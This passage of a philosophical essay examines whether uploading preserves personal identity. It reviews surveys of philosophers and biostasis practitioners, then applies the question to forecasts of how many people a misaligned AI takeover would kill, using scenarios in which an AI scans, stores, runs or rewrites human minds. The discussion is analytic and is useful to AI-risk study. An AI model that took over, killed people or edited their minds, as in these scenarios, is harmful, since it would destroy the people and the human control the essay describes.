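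Opinion has changed little since a 2009 survey. At departments comparable to those surveyed then, the share who thought people survive the teletransporter went from 36.2% to 36.0%, while the share who chose death rose from 31.1% to 34.3%.

### What "survival or death" leaves out

The uploading question is closest to Case A, but it leaves out details that several philosophers consider decisive. "Replaced" could mean that a scanner destroys the brain and a computer starts up afterwards, or that devices take over one neuron at a time. Weber thinks people can survive the second procedure but not the first, so he would have to guess which one Bourget and Chalmers had in mind. They also didn't say whether the emulation was conscious.

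Parfit's view also doesn't fit neatly into a choice between survival and death. In his 2012 lecture he held that his Replica would not be him, which suggests the answer "death". Yet he thought this kind of death was about as good as ordinary survival. A philosopher who agreed with him and one who was terrified of the machine could both choose "death". So the 54% who chose death for uploading may not all think Ana has lost everything that matters.

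Bourget and Chalmers tested whether philosophers answered the teletransporter question differently depending on whether they saw it before or after the question on theories of identity, and found no significant effect. This is mildly reassuring, because order did affect answers about the trolley problem. One question asked about diverting a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people onto a track where it will kill one. Another asked about stopping the trolley by pushing a man off a bridge. Among philosophers who took a side on both questions and wouldn't push the man, 83.6% would divert the trolley if they saw the diversion question first, but only 67.1% if they saw the bridge question first.

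### People who preserve brains

Practitioners of biostasis, who preserve people after death in the hope of later revival, are much more optimistic. In their 2025 survey, McKenzie and colleagues asked respondents what they thought of whole brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming it was done as well as possible. Of the 22 who answered, 16 (73%) at least leaned towards expecting it to be revival with continuity of experience, including 13 who mostly or fully expected this. Five (23%) at least leaned against, including four who mostly or fully expected that it would not be revival. One was unsure.

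The sample is tiny, and it came from the speakers at a biostasis conference and the researchers' own professional networks. It is also hard to tell whether working in the field makes people optimistic or optimists choose the field. Someone who believes that an emulation would be a stranger has less reason to make a career of preserving brains for emulation. The philosophers' survey has the same problem. At the leading departments, 74% of philosophers of religion believed in God, compared with 13% of philosophers generally, and few people would attribute this to the specialists having seen better evidence.

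The survey also offered no answer for respondents who expected "revival" without "continuity of experience", or the reverse. McKenzie and colleagues told anyone uninterested in biostasis for themselves to imagine how a particular person who had signed up would answer, so some of the 22 answers may be guesses about someone else's views.

Even among people who want to be preserved, support for emulation may be below 73%. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey of cryonicists, who arrange to have their bodies or brains stored at very low temperatures. Only about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter, which is a looser standard than numerical identity.

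On average, the practitioners also gave a 62% chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved in 2025 or earlier. McKenzie and colleagues asked about technical feasibility separately from whether emulation would be genuine revival, so a respondent could be certain that emulation would work and still believe that the patient would stay dead.

### Neuroscientists and doctors

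Two other surveys are easy to misread in the same way. The neuroscientist Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked neuroscientists how likely a well-preserved brain was to retain long-term memories, and the median answer was 40%. They asked doctors how likely it was that a patient preserved in this way could ever be revived, and the typical answer was 25%.

The neuroscientists' figure is about whether the information is still there, and the doctors' figure is about whether revival is possible. Neither is the probability that an upload would be the person whose brain was scanned. Ana's cases already assume an accurate scan, and the dispute is about whether the resulting emulation would be her. Revival could mean repairing the original brain, which an animalist would call survival. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the two figures, or to substitute either for the 0.6 used earlier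 as an illustrative credence that a conscious emulation of Ana would be Ana.

### Experiments with the public

Williams got opposite reactions by telling the same story in two ways, and the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno (2010) tested whether ordinary people react as he expected. In *Intuitions about Personal Identity*, they report that people asked in the abstract what someone needs in order to survive mostly mentioned psychological characteristics such as memories. People given a story like Williams's, in which a patient loses his memories and then faces pain, tended to say that he would still be there to feel it. The framing therefore affected people's answers, but after considering the story as well, most still held that psychological characteristics are needed.

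Nichols and Bruno thought this gave some support to psychological theories, at least for anyone who thinks such theories should rest on common intuitions. The support is limited, because asking whether "he" will feel the pain invites people to think about the living body on the operating table, which obviously can feel pain, without deciding who is in it. The abstract question is also biased, because it is easy to say that memories are essential when nobody is about to lose any. Chalmers's BioDave and Parfit's man on Mars both rely on reactions to one telling of a story, so these results are a reason to tell each story in other ways before trusting the reaction.

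In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Sara Weaver and John Turri (2018) gave people stories in which a person was duplicated and seemed to be in two places at once. Participants consistently judged that the same person was in both places. This is surprising because most of the theories discussed so far assume that one person can't be in two places at once, and philosophers usually treat this as common sense. The participants' judgments conflict with Brown's view that nothing is more fundamental to the idea of a particular person than there being only one of her, but agree with Wiley's view that both uploads in Case C were Ana.

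The experiments undermine the claim that everybody finds branching absurd, and a philosopher who relies on that claim now needs an argument for it. But the experiments don't rebut the headache argument, no matter how many people would call Lefty and Righty the same person. Participants might also have meant something looser than numerical identity.

Children seem to distinguish between copying a body and copying a mind. In *Do Children Think that Duplicating the Body also Duplicates the Mind?* (2012), Bruce Hood, Nathalia Gjersoe and Paul Bloom showed five- and six-year-olds a machine that appeared to duplicate a live hamster. The children were more likely to say that the second hamster had the first one's physical features than that it had its memories. If adults keep some of this intuition, part of their resistance to uploading may come from a belief that memories can't be copied, which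 would be false by stipulation in Ana's cases.

Other research asks whether people approve of uploading, which is a different question from whether they think a person survives it. *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), by Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, found that these enthusiasts view the technology more favourably than other people do. Their later study, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, found that beliefs about an afterlife and about the meaning of existence help predict who approves. Someone could disapprove of uploading because she thinks it is a way of surviving and that people ought to die when their time comes. Others could approve of it only as a harmless way to leave their grandchildren a simulation that talks like them.

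### How much weight opinion deserves

Among philosophers who chose a side, about 34% thought people survive uploading, and about 47% thought they survive the teletransporter. These figures are a reasonable starting point for someone with no view of her own, but they are not reliable odds. The answers of a thousand philosophers are not independent, because many of them have read the same few thought experiments, often in Parfit's versions. None of them has any evidence from an actual upload. Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that philosophers' opinions are a guide to the truth.

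The figures are better evidence of which premises are disputed than of whether Ana would survive. About a third of philosophers reject the premise that the Replica isn't Parfit, and even more reject the premise that he is, so neither side can assume that others share its reaction.

### Asking the uploads

Of the 1,016 philosophers who answered the uploading question, about 27% said "survival" and 54% said "death". If an AI scanned them all, ran a faithful emulation of each and repeated the question on the first morning, each upload would give the same answer as its original. More than five hundred uploads would therefore maintain that the procedure had killed the person whose memories they had.

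One of the practitioners surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues made the same point, writing that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast "would continue to express enthusiasm about it". An upload's report is therefore biased toward whatever the original believed. If only volunteers upload, and most of them volunteer because they expect to survive, nearly all the uploads will report success. Their families may find these reports very persuasive, but they would hear the same reports if every volunteer had died.

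For the same reason, the upload's testimony was no help in Case A. A listener who was 60% confident that the upload was Ana should remain 60% confident whether it says "I survived" or says that Ana is gone.

An upload could change its mind later, as Ana could have. If it found a new argument, other people could assess the argument for themselves. But if it simply grew more confident over the years that it was Ana, the obvious explanation would be that it has her name and memories, misses her sister, and would find it very uncomfortable to go on believing that all of them belonged to a dead woman.

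## Whether people uploaded without consent count as dead

When philosophers call uploading death, they usually mean that the upload is a different person. Writers on AI risk also use the word when they forecast how many people an AI takeover would kill, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. If an AI scans everyone in a city and then burns the city down, two forecasters who agree on every event can still report death tolls that differ by millions, because one counts the scanned people as dead and the other doesn't.

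### Death with an afterlife

In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares does not rule out that people might have a small future after a takeover, in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. But he sees no plausible future for humanity that avoids something he counts "pretty squarely" as death, such as a fire that consumes everybody's bodies and sends them to "whatever afterlives are in store". He points out that most people say they believe in an afterlife but still warn their friends about deadly dangers without mentioning it. In another exchange, he says he is often happy to add that an AI might sell people's brain states to aliens. But he compares demanding that he always add this to demanding that anyone who recommends seat belts mention the possibility that nobody can really die.

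Ordinary usage supports Soares. A Christian who says her grandmother died doesn't mean that her grandmother no longer exists. Someone who thinks Ana survives as her upload could agree that Ana died in the scanner, if "died" means only that her body did. Soares's usage therefore leaves open whether anyone survived in the strict sense.

The comparison works better for warnings than for forecasts. The AI would make the scans itself, so anyone asking what it would do with people would want to know about the scans, whereas a driver's afterlife, if there is one, has nothing to do with the car. Replying to Greenblatt, Soares conceded that the concept of death "gets dodgy" if the AI sells several copies of one person (Case C), if a copy first runs billions of years later (Case A), or if the buyers distort the person's mind before restoring it (Case D). He considers the topic a tangent.

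Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky called their book on AI risk *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend but leave them paralysed from the neck down, and nobody would mention that possibility when shouting the warning.

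### Greenblatt's definition and estimate

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of the people then alive. He gives a 25% chance of extinction and expects about 35% of people to die otherwise, which gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 0.51. Most of these deaths come from the takeover itself or from rapid industrial growth that makes the Earth uninhabitable. In a later comment, he gave about a 35% chance that industrial growth alone kills more than half of humanity or does something similarly bad to them.

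Under Greenblatt's unusual definition of death, uploading someone counts as killing her if she didn't agree to it and wouldn't be fine with it on reflection, even if she objects only to what happens to her afterwards. Otherwise it doesn't. Greenblatt also agreed with a commenter that an upload that stays paused forever counts as a death, so Ana is dead in Case E. He expects permanent pauses to be rare, because running some uploads would take almost none of an AI's resources.

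He doesn't think the definition affects his estimate much. An AI would give up little more by keeping people alive in their bodies than by uploading them, because its main loss either way is the delay while it rounds them up. An AI that cared slightly about people would probably respect their wish to stay biological. The same commenter who questioned his treatment of consent replied that uploads would appeal to a wider range of buyers, so an AI that hoped to trade people might prefer to scan them. If that is right, whether billions of people count as dead could depend on the definition.

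Other disagreements about the death toll depend little on what counts as death. In 2026, John Clark Levin put expected fatalities after a takeover at around 89% of humanity. He gives a 29% chance that superintelligence causes extinction or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, and an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people. If "takeover" covers just these outcomes, and about half of humanity dies on average in the middle range, expected fatalities are (29 + 4) / 37, or 89%. Levin thinks that people would fight back, and that an AI able to defeat them could probably kill everyone many times over, so it would be unlikely to stop halfway. Greenblatt could agree with Levin about what counts as death and still disagree with this argument.

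### Whether the distinction matters to the public

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told Soares that the chance of an AI takeover killing billions was more like 50% than 99%, and that Soares should take seriously the possibility that an AI would care slightly about people. But Christiano hadn't thought much about the figure, because he found the risk unacceptable whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%. He also cared whether humanity would build a flourishing civilisation, not only whether people would literally die.

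Carl Shulman, who also works on AI risk, thought the distinction mattered a great deal to everyone else, because most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He argued that it would be "deceptive rhetoric" for someone who believed an AI might well spare people to tell the public that it would almost certainly kill them. He compared it to a climate activist falsely claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill everybody. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, and doubted that most people would, on reflection, care mainly about themselves and their loved ones.

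In a separate discussion, Kaj Sotala suggested that most reasonable people would consider being kept as a brain scan, and perhaps subjected to arbitrary cruelties, no better than being killed, and would see insisting on the difference as nitpicking. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He thought it would matter a good deal if people were likely to get a solar system or two and live decent lives there.

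Sotala and Habryka were describing different outcomes, and both could be right about the public's reaction. Shulman's concern is reasonable, but a forecaster can address it without a theory of personal identity by estimating separately how many bodies the AI is likely to destroy and what it is likely to do with any scans. "It will kill you" is an adequate summary only for people who think uploading is death.

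### Three reasons to object

Greenblatt's rule depends only on whether Ana would be fine with the upload on reflection. She could object for at least three reasons. She might think that the woman who wakes up in the computer is somebody else. She might think that the woman is her, but that the AI had no right to scan her without permission. Or she might not mind the scan but hate the life that the AI gives her upload. Only the first is a reason to think that she no longer exists.

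The other objections can be just as serious, but they don't show that Ana is dead. A woman held for a week in a kidnapper's cellar is still alive. If the upload is Ana and the AI mistreats her, recording her as dead hides that she is the one suffering.

Relying on consent can also lead us to miss a death. Suppose animalism is true, and a volunteer uploads herself because she expects to wake up in the computer. She agreed to the procedure, so Greenblatt wouldn't count her as dead, but she has stopped existing. He could require informed consent, but then nobody could apply the rule without first deciding whether the upload would be her. Even a fully informed volunteer might accept her own death because she wanted somebody with her memories to look after her sister.

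Greenblatt wants to estimate how often something about as bad as death would happen to people, so it makes sense for his rule to include outcomes that they would consider that bad. These are good objections to the rule as a theory of survival, but he doesn't offer it as one.

The rule also needs to specify who does the reflecting. If it is the upload, an AI could reduce the number of people counted as dead by editing everyone to approve. Greenblatt blocks this by counting such rewiring as death, so the rule must depend on what the unedited Ana would think. The AI could still influence her by controlling her options. The commenter imagined an AI that lets people choose between dying, living at some ordinary standard, and living as uploads at a standard a thousand times higher. Most people might choose uploading after thinking about it, but the commenter called this "pretty ambiguous consent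 at best" and thought it would seem closer to death by most people's current values. Greenblatt agreed that such cases were messy. A month of reflection might also change Ana's mind about personal identity, so the number of people counted as dead could depend on how long they have to think.

### Whether attitudes could decide who survives

Ana's refusal made no difference to who her upload was, but some philosophers think that a person's attitudes partly determine what she can survive. In *Temporal Phase Pluralism* (2001), David Braddon-Mitchell and Caroline West explore the idea that the conditions for someone's survival can depend on her desires or her community's practices. In *Self-Made People* (2016), David Kovacs argues that we partly determine what we refer to when we say "I", and he later extended this view to survival over time.

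Suppose several things are in Ana's chair, including an animal that will die in the scanner and a longer-lasting thing that will include the upload. On Kovacs's view, Ana is whichever of them best fits her beliefs about herself. If she thinks of herself as a mind that could move to a computer, she is the longer-lasting thing and survives the scan. Bea, who thinks of herself as an animal, would die in the same scanner.

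Believing that you will survive the procedure is different from consenting to it. Ana could believe that she would survive and still fight the machines all the way to the scanner, while Bea could sign a consent form knowing that the procedure would kill her.

One objection is that nobody can escape death by changing her mind. A woman falling from a bridge can't save herself by deciding that she is the river. A defender can reply that attitudes only determine which of several plausible candidates is her, and the river isn't one. But suppose Bea reads Parfit the night before her scan and starts to think of herself as a pattern of memories. The scanner destroys the same brain and the same program runs afterwards whether or not she reads him, so it is hard to believe that the reading saved her life. If attitudes did determine survival, an AI could also kill fewer people by promoting uploading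 before it scanned anyone.

The defender can say that Bea's reading changed only what she calls "I", not what happens to anything in the chair. This makes the view easier to accept but survival less comforting, because Bea's fear was never about what "I" refers to. If "I" refers to different things under her old and new beliefs, there may also have been two overlapping people in the chair. Braddon-Mitchell, West and Kovacs all allow for overlapping people, but the overlap makes it harder to count how many died.

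### Counting eight billion people

The following figures are invented. An AI takes over a world of 8 billion people, and 1 billion die before it can scan them. It destructively scans the other 7 billion and later runs one faithful, conscious emulation of each. On reflection, 4.2 billion of the people it scanned (60%) would accept this, and the other 2.8 billion would not.

| View or usage | Deaths | Reason |
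|---|---|---|
| Animalism | 8 billion | None of the organisms survives |
| Soares's usage | 8 billion | The AI destroys everyone's body |
| Unbranched psychological continuity, with any reliable cause | 1 billion | Each scanned person has exactly one successor |
| Greenblatt's rule | 3.8 billion | 1 billion unscanned, plus 2.8 billion who would object |

The death toll ranges from 12.5% to 100% of humanity depending on who counts as dead, even though everyone agrees about what the AI did. If the AI runs two emulations from every file at the same moment, the psychological view's no-branching condition raises its toll from 1 billion to 8 billion. Under Greenblatt's rule, the toll rises only if some people who would have accepted one upload object to two.

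An attitude-dependent theory could also imply 3.8 billion deaths, but only if the 4.2 billion who accept uploading do so because they think of the uploads as themselves. Those who accept it only because they are glad to leave a successor would still be dead.

Parfit's view doesn't fit into the table. His late remark that a Replica wouldn't be him suggests 8 billion deaths, but his formula from the same period doesn't settle the case of the 7 billion uploads. He would say that about 1 billion people lost what fundamentally matters, and that this is the important figure. He would treat the choice between 1 billion and 8 billion deaths as a choice of description.

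Someone who is unsure which view is right can calculate an expected death toll. If the credence that scanned people survive consciously is 0.3, as in the earlier illustration, and every other outcome counts as death, the expected toll is 0.3 × 1 billion + 0.7 × 8 billion = 5.9 billion. On these assumptions, the actual toll would be either 1 billion or 8 billion.

### Survival worse than death

Even with a low death toll, the outcome could be bad. Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes guessed that many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens to keep in a zoo. Greenblatt says people could suffer fates as bad as death or worse.

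Suppose the AI runs all 7 billion uploads in conditions so terrible that none of the people it scanned would accept them on reflection. On the psychological view, only 1 billion people have died, though the 7 billion survivors may prefer death. On Greenblatt's rule, the toll rises from 3.8 billion to 8 billion, the same as if the AI had deleted every file, even though deleting the files would have prevented the suffering. An animalist would also count 8 billion deaths, and would add that the AI is torturing 7 billion new people it created.

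## Whether an archive of scanned minds means humanity escaped extinction

Humanity could survive the deaths of all eight billion people now alive. Suppose the AI kills everyone and deletes every scan, but keeps frozen human embryos and later raises children from them. Everyone who was alive at the takeover would be dead, but there would be a new generation of human beings. Conversely, humanity might end even if everyone survived as an upload, each running alone on a distant computer.

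Counting deaths therefore can't settle whether humanity went extinct. The answer depends on what "humanity" means, and people use the word for at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "humanity"

"Humanity" can mean the biological species *Homo sapiens*. The EA Forum's *Human extinction* uses this sense, defining extinction as the destruction of all members of the species.

"Humanity" can also mean the people now alive, as when someone warns that an AI could kill all of humanity. Humanity in this sense will be gone in about 120 years even if nothing goes wrong.

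Sometimes "humanity" means a society that hands down its culture. The philosopher Johann Frick imagines successive generations of humans who don't know that anyone came before them, so each has to start from scratch. As Finneron-Burns reports in *‘Humanity’*, Frick thinks the species survives in this case but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost.

Lastly, "humanity" can mean whoever carries a valuable future. Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the philosopher Toby Ord would include any new kinds of moral agent that humans give rise to. Conscious uploads would very probably qualify, but so might the AI. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres points out that a superintelligence that wiped out our species would be intelligent life from Earth. On Bostrom's definition, humanity would have escaped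 extinction even if the AI had killed everyone and scanned nobody. An archive can make a difference only on a narrower definition, such as one Torres quotes from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, which counts our descendants as human only if their moral status is at least comparable to ours.

Finneron-Burns combines several of these meanings, arguing that humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. She supports this with cases in which the species survives but humanity seems to be over. In one, a catastrophe leaves only a man and a woman, who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason. She concludes that humanity would also end if uploads replaced humans, even if the uploads could do everything humans can.

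She accepts that this conclusion needs a reason to care about bodies, and suggests one based on Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. It may matter to us that our own kind makes the discoveries and writes the songs. That is a good reason to mind being replaced by machines that were never human, but a weaker reason to mind being replaced by uploads, since Ana's sister could easily feel closer to Ana's upload than to a stranger with a human body.

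### Hull's argument about species

If "humanity" means the species, one might hope that an AI could bring it back later. In *A Matter of Individuality*, the philosopher of biology David Hull (1978) argued that a species is a historical entity, located in a particular region of space and time. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Species are the things that evolve by natural selection.
2. Selection can act on a species only if its generations are connected in space and time.
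3. Therefore a species is a particular lineage, and an organism outside the lineage doesn't belong to it, however similar it is.

*Consilience Historicity and the Species Problem* (2019) concludes that the members of a species can't be scattered throughout the universe. In Hull's example, if a species of wild turkey one day gave rise to birds genetically identical to dodos, they would be a different species, and the dodo would still be extinct. TalkOrigins' *Evolution and Philosophy* applies the view to people, saying that if all humans died next year, humans could never arise again.

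Slater and Clatterbuck dispute this in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*, borrowing a reply from the philosopher Judith Crane. Even if species are things that can evolve, and evolving requires connected generations, it doesn't follow that the generations of every species must be connected at all times, just as the fact that cars can run on petrol doesn't mean every car has petrol in its tank. Slater and Clatterbuck also describe fertile plants that scientists grew from fruit tissue that had lain in Siberian permafrost for 30,000 years. If that tissue had been the last of its kind, it would be strange to call the new plants a different species.

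They go further and argue that organisms built from stored genetic information might, for some purposes, belong to the old species. The turkeys' descendants resemble dodos by coincidence, whereas a genome copied from a dodo has the right sort of history. But they think some connections are too loose to count. If engineers designed cold-tolerant elephants from scratch, with mammoths only as inspiration, the result would arguably not be mammoths.

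This is a good reply to the claim that an extinct species can never return. It applies to the frozen embryos, and perhaps to children grown from a stored genome, but not to Ana's file, which describes a brain. A running emulation has no cells and can't have children with a human, so it isn't a member of *Homo sapiens* even on a generous view of what can restore a species.

Restoring the species is also easier than restoring a person. Slater and Clatterbuck note that a clone of Hitler wouldn't be Hitler but would presumably be human. An AI with enough stored tissue could restore *Homo sapiens* without restoring anyone who had died.

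### What counts as extinction

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct if every human in the universe is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. He doesn't count uploads as deaths if the people uploaded would accept it on reflection, so one such upload is enough to prevent extinction. But if all eight billion people would object, humanity is extinct even if all eight billion uploads are running. He excludes simulated humans with no real causal connection to anyone now alive, so an AI couldn't prevent extinction by simulating people it invented.

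If the AI stores everyone and first runs the files in year 301, it is unclear whether those people were dead when the 300-year limit passed. Greenblatt counts an upload as dead if it stays paused forever, but these people were paused only temporarily.

Torres distinguishes at least six kinds of extinction. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) describes three of them. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* disappears forever, and final extinction happens if it also leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if it leaves successors who lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. Torres thinks a misaligned AI that killed everyone would cause terminal but not final extinction, because the AI would be our successor. If it then did nothing but make paperclips, that would be normative extinction.

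If biological humans disappeared forever and only uploads remained, that would be a terminal extinction. Whether it would also be a normative extinction depends partly on whether the uploads were conscious. Torres (2025) warns in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that people who say they oppose human extinction may want opposite things, since one may hope to preserve our species and another to replace it.

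Bostrom and Ord use the wider idea of an existential catastrophe, roughly the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. Extinction is one way for this to happen. Bostrom's other examples include a civilisation that collapses and never recovers, and a small population that survives in misery.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) also uses "survive" more strictly than the dictionary does. Under its definition, humanity fails to survive if AI eliminates human life, drastically reduces the population over thousands of years, or becomes so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. Humanity still counts as surviving if AIs hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

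### Three archives

Suppose the AI has scanned everyone, no biological humans remain, and it never grows any more. It could use the files in three ways.

In the Vault, it stores them and nobody ever runs one. In the Reading Room, it occasionally runs one person, perhaps to ask about life before the takeover, and then shuts the emulation down. It always starts from the original file, so the person remembers nothing from earlier visits, and they never meet another upload. In the City, it runs everyone together continuously. The residents work, quarrel, make laws and raise new digital minds from infancy.

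The table assumes that the emulations are conscious and that the AI treats the City's residents decently.

| Meaning of "humanity" | Vault | Reading Room | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| The species | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The people alive at the takeover | Gone, unless people can exist as stored patterns | Survive only while running, if people can survive uploading at all | Survive, if people can survive uploading |
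| A society with its culture | Gone | Gone | Continues |
| The bearer of a valuable future | Gone | Almost entirely gone | Continues, if the residents have enough freedom and room to grow |

The Reading Room is the most instructive case because it could preserve every person without preserving a society. The people in it would be even worse off than Frick's generations who start from scratch and Finneron-Burns's lone couple, since both groups at least have one another.

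The City could keep a society going even if all the uploads were new people. An animalist who thinks that Ana died in the scanner can accept that her upload speaks her language, knows her recipes and votes in the same elections as her neighbours' uploads. Societies replace their members all the time, though usually more gradually. Theories of personal identity therefore matter much less for the survival of Ana's culture than for her own survival.

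But if none of the uploads is conscious, the City contains only the outward behaviour of a society. Anyone who thinks value requires experience would call this outcome a normative extinction.

### A file that somebody could still run

Nobody in the Vault has a thought after the last scan. But someone with a suitable machine could run the files at any time, so it is tempting to say that humanity isn't extinct.

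Under Torres's minimal definition, humans have gone extinct if there were once humans and later there are none. Slater and Clatterbuck similarly call a species extinct when it has no living members. They compare such a species to a synthetic element that physicists make once and that quickly decays. It would be misleading to say the element still exists just because somebody could make more. Some people instead think extinction is permanent by definition.

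On this understanding, humanity is extinct in the Vault in year 200, whatever happens later. If someone changed the plan and started a City from the files in year 300, humanity would exist again, if uploads count as part of humanity.

If extinction must be permanent, whether humanity is extinct in year 200 depends on what will happen later, not on what could happen. A man who dies a bachelor never married, even if he had offers. Likewise, if nobody ever runs the files, humanity was already extinct in year 200, even though somebody could have run them the next day.

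An alien who inspected every file in year 200 couldn't tell whether humanity was permanently extinct. It is clearer to say that humanity is extinct and then state how likely it is to return.

One objection compares the Vault to a seed bank. If a disease killed every potato plant but left a store of good seed, few people would call potatoes extinct. But a dormant seed is alive and needs only soil and water to grow. The seed bank therefore corresponds to the freezer of embryos, while the Vault is more like a printed list of the potato's genes.

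### Whether an archive removes what is bad about extinction

Torres separates the process of going extinct, with its deaths and suffering, from the state of being extinct afterwards. People who hold what Torres calls an equivalence view think only the process can be bad. Torres broadly agrees, and would see nothing bad in the end of the species if everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered as a result.

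They judge an archive by whether it prevents harm to people now alive. The Vault doesn't, but the City does if the scanned people survive as its residents and live well. An animalist would say that the City saves none of them. Either way, the new minds born there don't make up for anyone's death. Torres adds that a doomed population might suffer a special despair, because nobody could truthfully say that it wasn't the end of the world. News of a City might relieve some of that despair if people believed it.

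Others think the worst thing about extinction is the loss of future people. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because if nobody survives, everything humanity might have become is lost too. On his reasoning, the Vault is as bad as the war that kills everyone, while the City could be more like the war with survivors.

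The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a stable population and lives of 100 years, there could be 500 trillion future people, who would live 50,000 trillion years in total. Eight billion uploads could match that total without any births if each ran for about 6.25 million years. A City with no children could therefore be acceptable to someone who wants as much happiness as possible, but not to someone who thinks it matters that new people come to exist.

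The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a further reason to regret extinction. He holds that valuing something involves wanting it to last, so the end of humanity would be shocking partly because it would also end singing, friendship and jokes. Others mention projects that take many generations and would be left unfinished, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. Finneron-Burns observes that people who care mainly about such achievements should not object if uploads or AIs carry them on.

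The Vault may contain every joke anyone alive remembered, but nobody tells them. In the Reading Room, Ana could perhaps finish her book if the AI ran her for long enough, but she would have no readers, and no later run of her file would remember writing it. People in the City could continue the sciences and the arts, but not the parts of human life that depend on bodies or the Earth.

The philosopher Günther Anders feared that extinction would bring a "second death" to people who had already died, because nobody would be left to remember them. The Vault's files hold memories of many of these people, but nobody remembers them unless someone runs the files.

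Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, notes that several theorists also value the existence of humanity itself, apart from the welfare of future people. One of them, Frick, locates this value in capacities such as language, moral sensitivity and the making of art. The City's residents would have these capacities, so on Frick's account their lack of bodies does not seem to remove any of this value. Someone who values the human animal for its own sake, however, would think the City had lost what mattered.

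David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, so he would count the City's births against it. He could regard the Vault as the best of the three outcomes and still condemn the killing that filled it.

### Survival without control

The AI owns the City's computers and can switch them off. Greenblatt's definition of a takeover excludes outcomes in which emulated minds hold an appreciable share of power, so the residents have almost none in his scenario.

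By Cappelen and colleagues' definition, humanity could survive this if uploads count as human. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* mentions a biological version that Cappelen and colleagues discuss, in which AIs take over world government but otherwise leave humans to flourish. The City's residents have lost control, but they keep their autonomy if they can choose their work, friends and beliefs. They lose it if the AI edits their wishes whenever those wishes become inconvenient, and then humanity hasn't survived in this sense, even though the City still has residents.

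The distinction is less secure in a computer than on Earth. A government that wants to change people's minds has to persuade or frighten them, and it often fails. The AI could rewrite the residents' minds overnight. Even if it never does, their freedom lasts only as long as it chooses to leave them alone.

Bostrom and Ord might call even a happy City an existential catastrophe. They might say the same if the AI scanned nobody, left eight billion people on Earth with their families and parliaments, and permanently kept the rest of the universe for itself. The species, the people and their culture would survive, but humanity would lose nearly all its potential.

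How much humanity would have lost depends on whether one considers the share of its potential that remains or the number of people who could still live. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive as uploads might take about a trillionth of an AI's resources. According to Torres, some longtermists (who give great weight to the far future) estimate that the universe could support at least 10^58 digital people. If the City could freely use a trillionth of those resources, it might have room for 10^46 of them. That is a trillionth of what humanity could have had, but far more than the 500 trillion people in Sagan's estimate.
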